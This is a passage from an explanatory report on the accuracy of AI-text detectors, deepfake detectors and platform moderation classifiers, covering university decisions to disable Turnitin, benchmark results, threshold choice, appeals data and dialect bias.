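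Turnitin, the detector that most universities adopted, is missing from nearly all of this evidence, including the work of Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, Isley and colleagues, and Bloomberg. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports a February 2026 study in which Turnitin was right about 61 percent of 192 texts and Originality.ai about 69 percent. The article is second-hand and links to a company that sells a detector. It gives only overall accuracy for a collection that included mixed human and AI writing, so the figure does not establish a false positive rate. But Turnitin's score is far below the near-perfect scores in the table, and a university that uses Turnitin cannot rely on Pangram's results.

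### Where detectors remain weak

Most tests measure whether a detector can separate wholly human texts from wholly AI-written ones, but much student writing is now neither. In a 2026 survey quoted in Do, 94 percent of British undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12 percent put AI-generated text directly into what they submitted. The rest presumably used it for ideas, summaries, corrections or rephrasing, and it isn't obvious how a detector should classify their essays.

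Turnitin's detector had trouble with mixed writing from the start. In a Washington Post test, the six samples it got fully right were all written entirely by students or entirely by ChatGPT. In its May 2023 update, Turnitin reported that 54 percent of the sentences it had wrongly highlighted were directly beside actual AI writing, and another 26 percent were two sentences away. So when a student uses AI for one paragraph, the false highlights tend to fall on the student's sentences around it, which makes the AI's contribution look larger than it is. At a university that allows limited use of AI, this could make a permitted essay look suspicious.

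Detector accuracy is hard to measure partly because researchers disagree over what counts as AI text. Dycke and colleagues gave a separate label to human words that the AI had corrected, but most existing test collections are built on the assumption that one author, human or machine, wrote the whole document. Human editing also changes detector scores. MercoPress describes a conference paper that ran 135,389 academic documents through 13 detectors before and after professional language editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave lower ones.

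Detectors also miss AI text more often when it imitates a particular writer or when somebody has edited it.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still did well on passages of fewer than 50 words, but they considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for them. Detectors may also flag human texts because they are short. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained a detector on human and AI passages in Kazakh. At its default threshold, it flagged 7.6 percent of full-length human passages, but 24.4 percent of human passages cut to their first 50 words. The AI passages in the training data were on average shorter than the human ones, and the detector had apparently learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI. After Ozaman raised the threshold, it flagged only 1 percent of the short human excerpts.

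Ozaman mainly studied the free detectors that an institution in Kazakhstan could download today. He collected Kazakh texts that provably existed before ChatGPT, from encyclopedias, news sites, other web pages and student essays, and ran five public detectors on them, all trained on English. One flagged 81.4 percent of the human passages. If 5 percent of submissions came from AI, 97 percent of that detector's flags would fall on honest writers, slightly worse than the 95 percent expected from choosing papers at random. Another detector flagged no passages, human or AI. Even with thresholds adjusted so that each detector flagged about 1 percent of human texts, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the AI passages.

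Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 valid, because others were broken, incomplete or read like machine translation. The detector with the 81.4 percent rate still flagged 28 of those 33. The large commercial detectors do not list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin returns no report for it, which protects students from a false score. But Ozaman found a vendor that serves Kazakh universities and advertises detection in Kazakh with false positives "reduced to 1%". His own detector suggests that such a rate is possible. It flagged 0.9 percent of human passages and caught 85 percent of text from the language models it was trained on. Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because he chose the detector's final configuration after seeing the test results.

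### The universities that switched it off

Universities began withdrawing AI-text detectors within months of the launch of Turnitin's detector, mainly over accuracy. The University of Pittsburgh's teaching centre tried a handful of detectors and told staff in June 2023 that it supported none of them, because false positives were too common. Few others acted so early, and Turnitin told The Markup that by the end of July only 2 percent of its customers had used a new option to hide the score.

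Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, followed on 16 August. It had used and tested the detector for several months, met with Turnitin and consulted other universities, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector*. In Do's account of the calculation behind the decision, Vanderbilt had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in the previous year, so a 1 percent false-positive rate would mean about 750 papers wrongly flagged. Like Washington State's later estimate, this assumes that humans wrote every paper. That is nearly true of papers from 2022, so 750 is a fair estimate if the 1 percent rate was right.

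Baylor University, in Texas, let its use of Turnitin's AI detector lapse at the end of 2023. "Too much uncertainty exists, much of it related to accuracy," it explained in *Turnitin AI Expiration*. The Australian National University began automatically checking all Turnitin submissions for AI writing on 5 April 2023. It disabled the function on 1 January 2024, according to a notice now on its page *AI writing detection now available in Turnitin* (2023).

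The University of Waterloo, in Canada, kept Turnitin's AI detector until September 2025. The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English, and a price in US dollars. Waterloo's technology staff had also tested the detector, and more than once it marked human text as 100 percent AI-generated. The university does not say how many texts they tried, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

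In Australia, universities' reasons for disabling detectors have since shifted away from accuracy. Curtin University disabled the detector on all its campuses from 1 January 2026. In *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), it cited "fostering trust and clarity" and making assessments secure and fair. The University of New England switched its detector off on 18 February 2026 because it no longer needed it. Students there may now use AI freely in learning tasks, and they take the assessments that certify their ability under controlled conditions. A more accurate detector would therefore make no difference to New England, though it might change Waterloo's decision.

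### Does later improvement vindicate the early adopters?

Defenders of the early adopters can point out that the worst results of 2023 came from detectors other than Turnitin's. The University of Melbourne, which kept Turnitin's detector, complains that the debate has often concerned free online tools "known to be poor quality", and that critics wrongly assume a high score leads automatically to an allegation. Turnitin did prioritize avoiding false positives, and its detector flagged none of the human-written texts in the one broad comparison that included it that spring. Using the detector also helped reveal its faults, since Turnitin discovered the problems with low scores and opening sentences partly because teachers questioned particular flags. Waiting also had a drawback. By mid-May, Turnitin's detector was already rating 3.5 percent of submissions as at least 80 percent AI-written,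 and if most of those flags were correct, many students were handing in essays they had not written.

A university that switched on Turnitin's detector in April 2023 had little evidence beyond the vendor's laboratory figures and a newspaper's test of 16 samples. It could not have known that Turnitin would do well in the June comparison. A teacher who relied on GPTZero that spring had evidence of similar quality, but GPTZero flagged half the human texts in that comparison. Some adopters were lucky in their choice of vendor. The benefits of learning from use do not justify the decision either, because a university could have run the detector for a term without showing anyone the scores, and Turnitin could have checked its 800,000 old papers before the launch instead of after it.

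The objection about timing seems decisive, because the strong results of 2025 and 2026 come from later versions, and mostly from other companies' products. They don't help a student whose 200-word answer Turnitin flagged in April 2023, a month before the company stopped scoring texts of that length. They are still a good reason for a university to test a current detector on its own students' work and reconsider whether to use one.

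Universities that gave up on detectors have the same reason to re-examine their evidence. Waterloo announced in September 2025 that "no products on the market" could effectively identify AI writing, but the studies it cited for unreliability dated from 2023 and 2024. Its own tests gave it grounds to distrust Turnitin, but its claim about the whole market was already out of date because Jabarian and Imas had published their results on 26 August.

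## Do deepfake detectors work outside the laboratory?

A few commercial detectors now classify still images from social media fairly well. Most others do far worse on such material than in their developers' own tests, and video and audio are harder to classify than stills. False-positive rates are also much less certain for deepfake detectors than for text detectors. One test of Pangram's text detector used nearly 10,000 human-written documents, while three recent tests of commercial image detectors used 15, 21 and about 32 genuine images.

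### Who uses the tools

Journalists and fact-checkers use detectors as one step in checking a suspicious picture or clip. The Columbia Journalism Review guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) lists Optic, Hive Moderation, V7, InVid and Deepware Scanner among the tools popular with them. For hard cases, fact-checkers can turn to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts led by the human-rights organisation WITNESS. Nobody seems to have counted how many newsrooms use detectors, or how often they decide what to publish based on a detector's score.

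Meta used AI detection internally before it opened a scanner to the public in the summer of 2026, according to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Google, OpenAI and TikTok also offer public checkers. These mostly look for an invisible watermark or signed metadata that the company's own AI tools attach to their output, which is closer to matching than to classification. A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real, because the image may come from another company's generator or may have lost the mark. Sarwar (2026), in *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos*, describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's scanner missed more than half of the images from Meta's own generator after they were cropped.

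Companies that check identities can use detectors to catch fraudsters who show a fake face to a webcam. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested one tool, Incode, that is built mainly for this purpose. Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, an account of tests by The New York Times in early 2026, reports that banks and insurers are also adopting detectors against fraud. There seem to be no public figures on how many genuine customers such checks turn away.

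There is little sign that police and courts routinely use deepfake detectors. When a faked recording of a Maryland school principal making racist remarks went viral in 2024, the Baltimore police called in two forensic experts and consultants from the FBI. A California judge who threw out a case over two fake videos noted a monotone delivery and missing pauses, which anyone could check by watching, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Advice to courts is mostly sceptical of detectors. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, the American National Center for State Courts (NCSC) warns that they are accurate on clean data but unreliable once somebody has filtered the file. A forensic investigator quoted in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) called every tool on the market a black box, because none shows how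 it arrives at its percentage.

Members of the public use detector results to win arguments. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a case in which Hive rated a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated. X users shared the result as proof that he was dead.

### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

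Developers usually train a detector on a public dataset in which researchers made all the fakes with a few known methods, then test it on other items from the same dataset or a similar one. Items on social media differ from the training data in several ways (distribution shift), and each difference can cause errors.

Detectors can miss clips from generators that were not in their training data, because different generators leave different traces. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told CJR for *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors "become out of date" if their training data lacks new types of fake. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, that dated from when generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, were the main concern. One classified 99 percent of the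 fake political images as real.

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested published detectors on more than 500,000 new face-swapped images they had made. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing gives 50 percent. Fewer than half the detectors exceeded 60 percent, and the worst scored 50.

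Platforms shrink and recompress uploaded files, which removes fine detail containing many of the traces that detectors look for. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases that reached the WITNESS network in even worse condition. One was a clip of an Israeli strike in Tehran, filmed from a monitor playing security-camera footage. Another was an alleged WhatsApp conversation with the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, which arrived as a recording of another device playing it. Degradation can hide a fake or make a genuine picture look suspicious. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, which sells an image detector, told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can cause false flags.

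As a partial exception, most detectors' AUC changed by less than a tenth when Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred or rotated their images further. They suggest that the images had already been processed so much on social media that a little more made no difference.

Many detectors are also limited by their training on faces. They cut out the face and analyse only that, so they cannot assess a fake explosion or a fake picture of a stolen ballot box. Incode rejects a picture if it finds no face or only a small one, so the user at least knows that the picture was not analysed. Wojciak and anlen report that footage of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison exposed the same weakness. In conflicts and disasters, fact-checkers need to verify such scenes most.

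Even genuine faces can differ from the ones in the training data. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) ran 16 detectors on real videos of conversations and found that they wrongly flagged the same person more often when silent than when speaking. All 16 did this on one collection of videos and 15 did on each of two others, although on those two the difference was statistically supported for only 8 and 11 detectors. The researchers had reset the threshold for each collection, so a badly placed cutoff does not explain the result. A bank that screens video calls with such a tool might be more likely to wrongly flag a customer who is listening than the same customer speaking.

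Speech detectors also do worse in languages missing from their training data. The WITNESS experts ran into this problem with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan dialects of Arabic. They sometimes did not know the language, so they had to rely on the tool and could not spot its mistakes.

The last cause is how researchers report results. Most studies of audio detectors give the equal error rate, which *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) defines as the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. As with the thresholds that Jabarian and Imas chose for text detectors, researchers can find this threshold only if they already know which recordings are fake, and they find a new one for every test set. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio detectors, therefore warns that the equal error rate can overstate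 how well detectors perform, and reports accuracy at a single threshold instead.

Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They ran five leading audio detectors on two collections of social media recordings, first with thresholds calculated from the test data and then with thresholds set beforehand. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the first collection, setting the threshold beforehand reduced one F1 score from 91 to 65 percent. The second collection was so hard that the threshold made little difference, with a score of 53 percent when it was calculated from the test data and 51 percent when it was set beforehand.

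Neither an F1 score nor an equal error rate shows a buyer whether a detector's errors fell on genuine recordings or on fakes. That can depend on the training data. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) trained the same model in two ways and applied the usual cutoff of 50 percent. The version trained on fakes from many generators made its mistakes on genuine speech, while the version trained on genuine speech from many sources made them on fakes.

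### Political fakes and a hard set of 100 images

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database. The database collects material that circulated on social media, mostly in the United States, and includes authentic items that people had called fake. Ten outside annotators labelled every item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then rechecked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and other evidence. The team used the detectors as sold or published. They accepted a commercial tool's own verdict where it provided one and applied a cutoff of 50 percent otherwise.

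The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 75 percent on images and 74 percent on videos, while four of the nine commercial image tools exceeded 94 percent. The commercial tools' accuracy looks less impressive because 86 percent of the images were fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would have been right 86 percent of the time. Four commercial tools did better than that, led by Reality Defender with 93.5 percent. On video, the same approach would have been right 82 percent of the time, and none of the three commercial tools matched it.

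The paper does not report how often the tools flagged genuine items, but this can be calculated from its accuracy figures and miss rates. It lists 18 real images and 27 real videos, yet its percentages fit only if there were 32 of each. Assuming there were, Reality Defender flagged 4 of the 32 genuine images, and Hive and AI or Not flagged one each. AI or Not flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos, while Hive flagged only 3 but missed two-thirds of the fakes. The sample is small and unusual, but it includes pictures whose authenticity somebody had disputed, which are the kind people run through a detector.

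A more recent comparison shows that detectors' performance depends heavily on the test images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models, five of them commercial services, on 21 genuine photographs and 79 fake images chosen to be difficult. The fakes included face swaps on real selfies, stills from AI video and small AI edits to real photographs. Most of the 100 images were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side.

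| Service | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 |

Hive caught 30 percent of these fakes, but about 82 percent of the political fakes in the earlier test. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that a user could plausibly trust only Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review. That seems too generous, since Neural Defend flagged 14 percent of the genuine photographs as fake and Reality Defender flagged 10 percent.

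The other three services missed fakes partly because of where the cutoff was set. TruthScan had an AUC of 92 percent, so it nearly always gave a fake a higher score than a genuine photograph, but most of the fakes scored below the cutoff of 50 percent. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but users can find the right one only by testing the tool on images whose origin they know. Lin and colleagues make the same point about ordinary users, and add that the best threshold changes as new generators and new kinds of compression appear.

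The New York Times got somewhat better results for genuine material. Its reporters ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools identified real images better than fake ones and did well on real videos, such as iPhone recordings and news clips. Seven of the tools could check audio, and the best two recognised AI voices even after heavy alteration. However, the article gives no error rates and does not describe tests on audio as degraded as the third-hand recordings fact-checkers receive.

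### NewsGuard's fifteen photographs

Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five detectors in late April and early May 2026. They chose 15 authentic images of the war between the United States and Iran, from sources such as Reuters, The New York Times and Google Earth, and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink or by replacing a flag. They used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50 percent or more as a verdict of AI.

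| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result both as nine images and as 73.33 percent, which would be eleven.)

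Ten of the 75 verdicts on authentic images were wrong, or 13 percent. That average means little because it depends on which five tools NewsGuard picked, and the differences between the tools are more informative. Hive and Sightengine cleared every authentic image but caught the fewest heavily altered ones, as one would expect of tools with cautious thresholds. But cautious thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because AI or Not separated the two groups better than either tool, with only one mistake on the authentic images and none on the 15 heavily altered ones.

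Fifteen images are too few to establish a low error rate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, Hive could have flagged none of them and still have a true false-positive rate as high as 18 percent. Adding the two earlier tests helps a little, since Hive flagged about 1 of 68 genuine images across all three, although the material differed and the software may have changed between tests.

ScamAI's 40 percent is just as imprecise, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent. But the audit supports the conclusion that ScamAI makes more false accusations than Hive on pictures like these. ScamAI flagged six authentic images that Hive cleared, and Hive flagged none that ScamAI cleared. If the two tools were equally prone to error, all six disagreements would fall on the same side only about 3 percent of the time. The same calculation for ZeroGPT's three errors gives 25 percent,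 so its apparent disadvantage could easily be due to chance.

The images also came from a single war. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that pictures from conflict zones often have the unusual lighting, high contrast and blur that lead to false positives. If so, these tools may be more accurate on ordinary photographs, but that doesn't help a fact-checker who uses them during a war.

### When does an edited photograph count as fake?

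The tools' results differed most on the 15 lightly edited images, of which they flagged between 27 and 93 percent. Much of this difference comes from what each tool is meant to detect. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that his company classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model is meant to flag images that AI generated or heavily edited, and that the company has other models for lighter changes. A perfect tool would flag all 15 images under ScamAI's definition and none under Sightengine's. Sightengine therefore missed 11 images by ScamAI's definition, and ScamAI wrongly flagged 14 by Sightengine's.

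Researchers have to decide what counts as fake before they can count errors. Lin and colleagues told their annotators to label memes, cartoons and ordinary Photoshop work as fake, and the team judged mixed items by their main message. If a tool that looks only for AI generation correctly found none in a Photoshop splice, the benchmark would still record a miss. Some of the failures in that test may therefore come from a mismatch between the labels and what the tool was built to detect.

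The amount of AI editing in a picture also says little about how much the edit changes its meaning. Blurring the background alters much of the image but may mislead nobody, whereas a change as small as a different flag can turn the picture into propaganda. Detectors that score the whole image tend to miss small edits because the untouched parts outweigh them. Deshmukh and colleagues consider small AI edits to real photographs their hardest category. When the White House posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, most of the detectors that The New York Times tried rated it real.

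The opposite error occurred with a video offered as evidence against protesters in Georgia. The WITNESS network's analysis flagged it as AI because it had blurred sections and a red circle around a key detail. Human experts explained that these were ordinary edits meant to draw attention to what mattered in the case. The Netanyahu video also appears to have had a filter or light edit that blurred the background, and NewsGuard suspects that this caused Hive's high score. If the filter used AI, Hive's result was arguably correct for the file, since the tool is built to find any trace of AI, even though the people who shared that result were wrong about the event.

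Watermark checkers have this problem too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even when that label is correct, it covers both an invented scene and a real photo brightened with AI, so a voter cannot tell from it whether the event took place.

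## How did automated moderation become standard, and how often is it wrong?

A large platform can measure its classifiers' errors far better than any university or newsroom can, because it has millions of its own moderation decisions and can have people recheck as many as it likes. NewsGuard, by comparison, had 15 authentic photographs for testing deepfake detectors. Outsiders can't repeat a platform's measurements because they rarely see the posts it removed. They have counts of removals and appeals, and some accuracy figures that the companies calculated themselves. In those figures, the share of wrong removals ranges from under 1 percent to more than 10 percent, depending on the company and the measure.

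### From user reports to automatic removal

The large platforms at first relied on users to report posts and on employees or contractors to decide whether to remove them. But users can report only what they have already seen, so a platform that wants to stop harmful material from spreading has to look for it. In the third quarter of 2018, machines first detected 81 percent of the 7.8 million videos that YouTube removed, according to YouTube (2018). In the same quarter of 2025, the share was 98 percent of about 12.1 million, based on counts in The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*.

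YouTube's classifiers normally flagged suspicious videos, and its reviewers decided whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that reviewers cleared "millions" of flagged videos each quarter, so those videos stayed up. YouTube was removing about 6 million videos a quarter just before the pandemic, so if "millions" means at least two million, at least a quarter of the software's flags were wrong.

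On some platforms, classifiers now also make most of the removals. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they made 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals in the EU, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 6,354 human moderators for the region in October 2024 and now has 3,738.

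### What happened when the reviewers went home

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its classifiers remove more videos on their own, knowing that some of those videos would break no rule, instead of limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. To soften the effect, it put extra resources into appeals and stopped issuing strikes, which are formal penalties against a channel, for most videos that no human had reviewed.

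The table uses YouTube's own counts. The figures for late 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), and those for the next two quarters come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The last row covers a quarter from 2022 or later and comes from Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube later revised its appeal data for late 2019, so the first row is approximate.

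| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as share of appeals | Reinstated, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 0.8% |

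In the spring of 2020, YouTube's removals nearly doubled from the previous quarter and its reinstatements almost quadrupled. YouTube received about 159,000 more appeals and reinstated about 120,000 more videos, so roughly three in four of the additional appeals succeeded. More generous handling of appeals may explain some of that, but the additional removals were very likely much less accurate than the usual ones. The figures do not isolate the effect of losing human reviewers, because YouTube also told its classifiers to "cast a wider net".

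Facebook also sent many reviewers home, but apparently preferred to remove too little. Tubefilter's article reports that removals on Facebook and Instagram fell by almost half for child sexual abuse content and by 79 percent for suicide-related content. Unless users suddenly posted much less of this material, a lot of it stayed up. The shortage of reviewers led to wrongful removals at one company and missed violations at another because the companies made opposite choices about what their software should do without supervision.

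Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube was bringing reviewers back by September. In the later quarter, only 15 percent of appeals succeeded, down from 25 percent in early 2020. But creators appealed nearly twice as often, so reinstated videos made up a slightly larger share of all removals than in early 2020. YouTube's removals had therefore become more accurate as measured by the success rate of appeals, but not as measured by the share of removals reversed.

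### Why appeals do not give an error rate

Creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020. If every removal that nobody appealed was correct, YouTube wrongly removed about 161,000 videos, or 1.4 percent of the total. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly removed about 5.6 million. These estimates are too far apart to use for validation. The true number is probably somewhere between them, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, while many people with a good case never do.

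Appeal figures for Google Shopping are also hard to interpret. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) states that users appealed fewer than 0.07 percent of automated actions on the service in the first half of that year. Google reversed its decision in 71 percent of the appeals it closed. These figures could be used to argue either that the software is unreliable, because most closed appeals succeeded, or that it is nearly perfect, because so few actions were reversed.

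Reversals also cover decisions other than removals. YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints from EU users in that half-year and upheld 193,764, but most of the reversals restored advertising income to a video. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, but that total includes suspended accounts and reduced visibility as well as removals. An unsuccessful appeal also doesn't prove that the removal was right, especially when a classifier decides the appeal too, as happened with Meta's removal of the Gaza strike footage.

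Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body to which EU users can take disputes with platforms, examined the content in nearly 600 disputes over removals in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The rate was highest for restricted goods and services, at 65 percent, and was 48 percent for nudity and sexual activity. In about two-thirds of removal disputes, the platform never supplied the content, and the centre decided for the user by default.

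Those default decisions shouldn't count as moderation errors. They make up 72 percent of the centre's decisions across all kinds of dispute, and including them would raise the share of decisions against the platforms from 59 to 88 percent. The 52 percent covers only cases in which the user was persistent enough to complain to an outside body and the platform handed over the post. If platforms were slower to hand over posts on which they expected to lose, the figure is too low. The figure also combines the mistakes of classifiers with those of human moderators. When users complained that a platform had left harmful content up, the centre disagreed with the platform more often, in 63 percent of cases.

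Appeals can expose a particular fault. After a reviewer wrongly added the Colombian police cartoon to Meta's matching bank, 215 users appealed the removals that followed, and 98 percent of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. The outcome was better in the board's breast cancer case, after which Meta improved how its software handles text in such pictures. In one 30-day period in 2023, the changes helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed outright.

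### The companies' own measurements

To find its error rate, a platform needs people to review a random sample of its decisions, including ones that nobody contested. Google's EU report gives such a figure for Maps, but the measures it uses for other services are hard to compare with that figure or with one another.

| Google service | Figure for the first half of 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
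| Maps | 88% | Correct automated decisions in a random sample of user contributions |
| Search, spam pages | About 99% | Flags that are correct |
| Play, apps | Below 1% | Automated actions that Google reversed on appeal |
| Shopping | Below 0.05% | Moderation actions that Google overturned |
| Advertisements | 0.17% | Fully automated decisions that later human review overturned |
| YouTube | 0.10 to 0.15% | Views that went to rule-breaking videos |

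YouTube's figure measures only what its automated systems miss. It may still be, as Google says, a good indication of how well those systems protect the community, but it would hardly have changed if YouTube had removed another million videos that broke no rules. The Maps figure does include wrongful removals, but it is an overall accuracy rate, so it also includes every ordinary review that the software correctly left up. It therefore doesn't give the share of removals that were wrong.

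More comparable figures are on the way. Platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025 give accuracy, precision and recall by service and language, according to Maynard, who has combined the reports of 33 services in a public dashboard. (Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for the detection rate.)

TikTok reports higher figures than Google Maps. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. For the second half, it reported that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The two figures may measure different things, so accuracy didn't necessarily fall. The 97.6 percent figure is a real estimate of precision if moderators rechecked a random sample, but it is almost useless if a decision counted as confirmed whenever nobody successfully appealed it.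 Taken at face value, an error rate of 2.4 percent would mean about 2.3 million wrongly removed uploads in the first half of 2026.

Meta has gone furthest in defining a measure of wrongful removal. In Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company defines it as the number of items that broke no rule but that its software or reviewers removed from Facebook or Instagram. Meta estimates the precision of its removals separately for each kind of violation and then adds up the errors:

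false positive volume = sum over all categories of: items removed × (1 − precision)

Average precision across all categories can be misleading because the categories differ so much in size. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If Meta removed 200 million spam posts with a precision of 99 percent and 8 million violent posts with a precision of 80 percent, it would have made 2 million mistakes on spam and 1.6 million on violence. Its overall precision would be 98.3 percent, and applying that average to the violent posts would suggest only about 140,000 mistakes.

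When Meta has too few samples to estimate a category's precision, it uses the figure for the next larger grouping. This is a reasonable statistical method, but it hides errors in the small categories where classifiers may be weakest.

In its integrity reporting around the end of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, and estimated that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. So up to about one in eight removals on Instagram may have been a mistake, even though any given innocent post was very unlikely to be removed. This is the base-rate effect again, and Meta deserves some credit for publishing both kinds of figure. Outsiders still can't check the figures or see which users' posts are wrongly removed, because they would need the sampled posts and the labels that Meta's reviewers gave them.

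The labels matter because these measurements all count a decision as correct when it matches the judgment of the platform's own human reviewers. Google states this assumption for Maps. If the people who check a sample misread a dialect the same way as the people who labelled the training data, they will record the classifier's mistake as a correct decision.

### Dialects, slurs and smaller languages

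Two studies from 2019 showed how such misreadings get into classifiers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) took collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for offensiveness and used a statistical model to estimate which were in African American English. They then trained classifiers on two of the collections. One classifier wrongly labelled 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9 percent of those in the English that the model associated with white users. In an experiment on the labelling itself, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told that it was probably in African American English.

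Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and ran them on a separate set. Classifiers from all five collections predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English. This is weaker evidence of error because the test tweets had no labels, so the gap could come from false positives or from real differences in what people wrote.

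Both teams mainly tested classifiers they had built from research data, so the 46 percent figure does not measure the error rate of moderation on Twitter or Facebook, then or now. The mechanism could operate wherever annotators judge speech from a community they don't know.

Reclaimed slurs cause similar trouble for newer language models. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Kezar, Morstatter and colleagues wrote test posts from 109 templates in which slurs against LGBTQ people appear without contempt, and had gender-queer annotators judge them. Five language models tended to flag such posts as harmful. They did worst when the text indicated that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, with F1 scores of 0.24 or lower. These scores show that the models made little use of the writer's identity, which matters most to a human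 reader. The templates are artificial and deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Meta's terrorism classifiers "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time", according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), an article by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The figure is several years old and comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. It probably means that 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, because the literal reading, that Meta deleted about three-quarters of all peaceful posts in Arabic, can't be right. That would still be a terrible result, but it would be a positive predictive value of 23 percent, not a false-positive rate of 77 percent.

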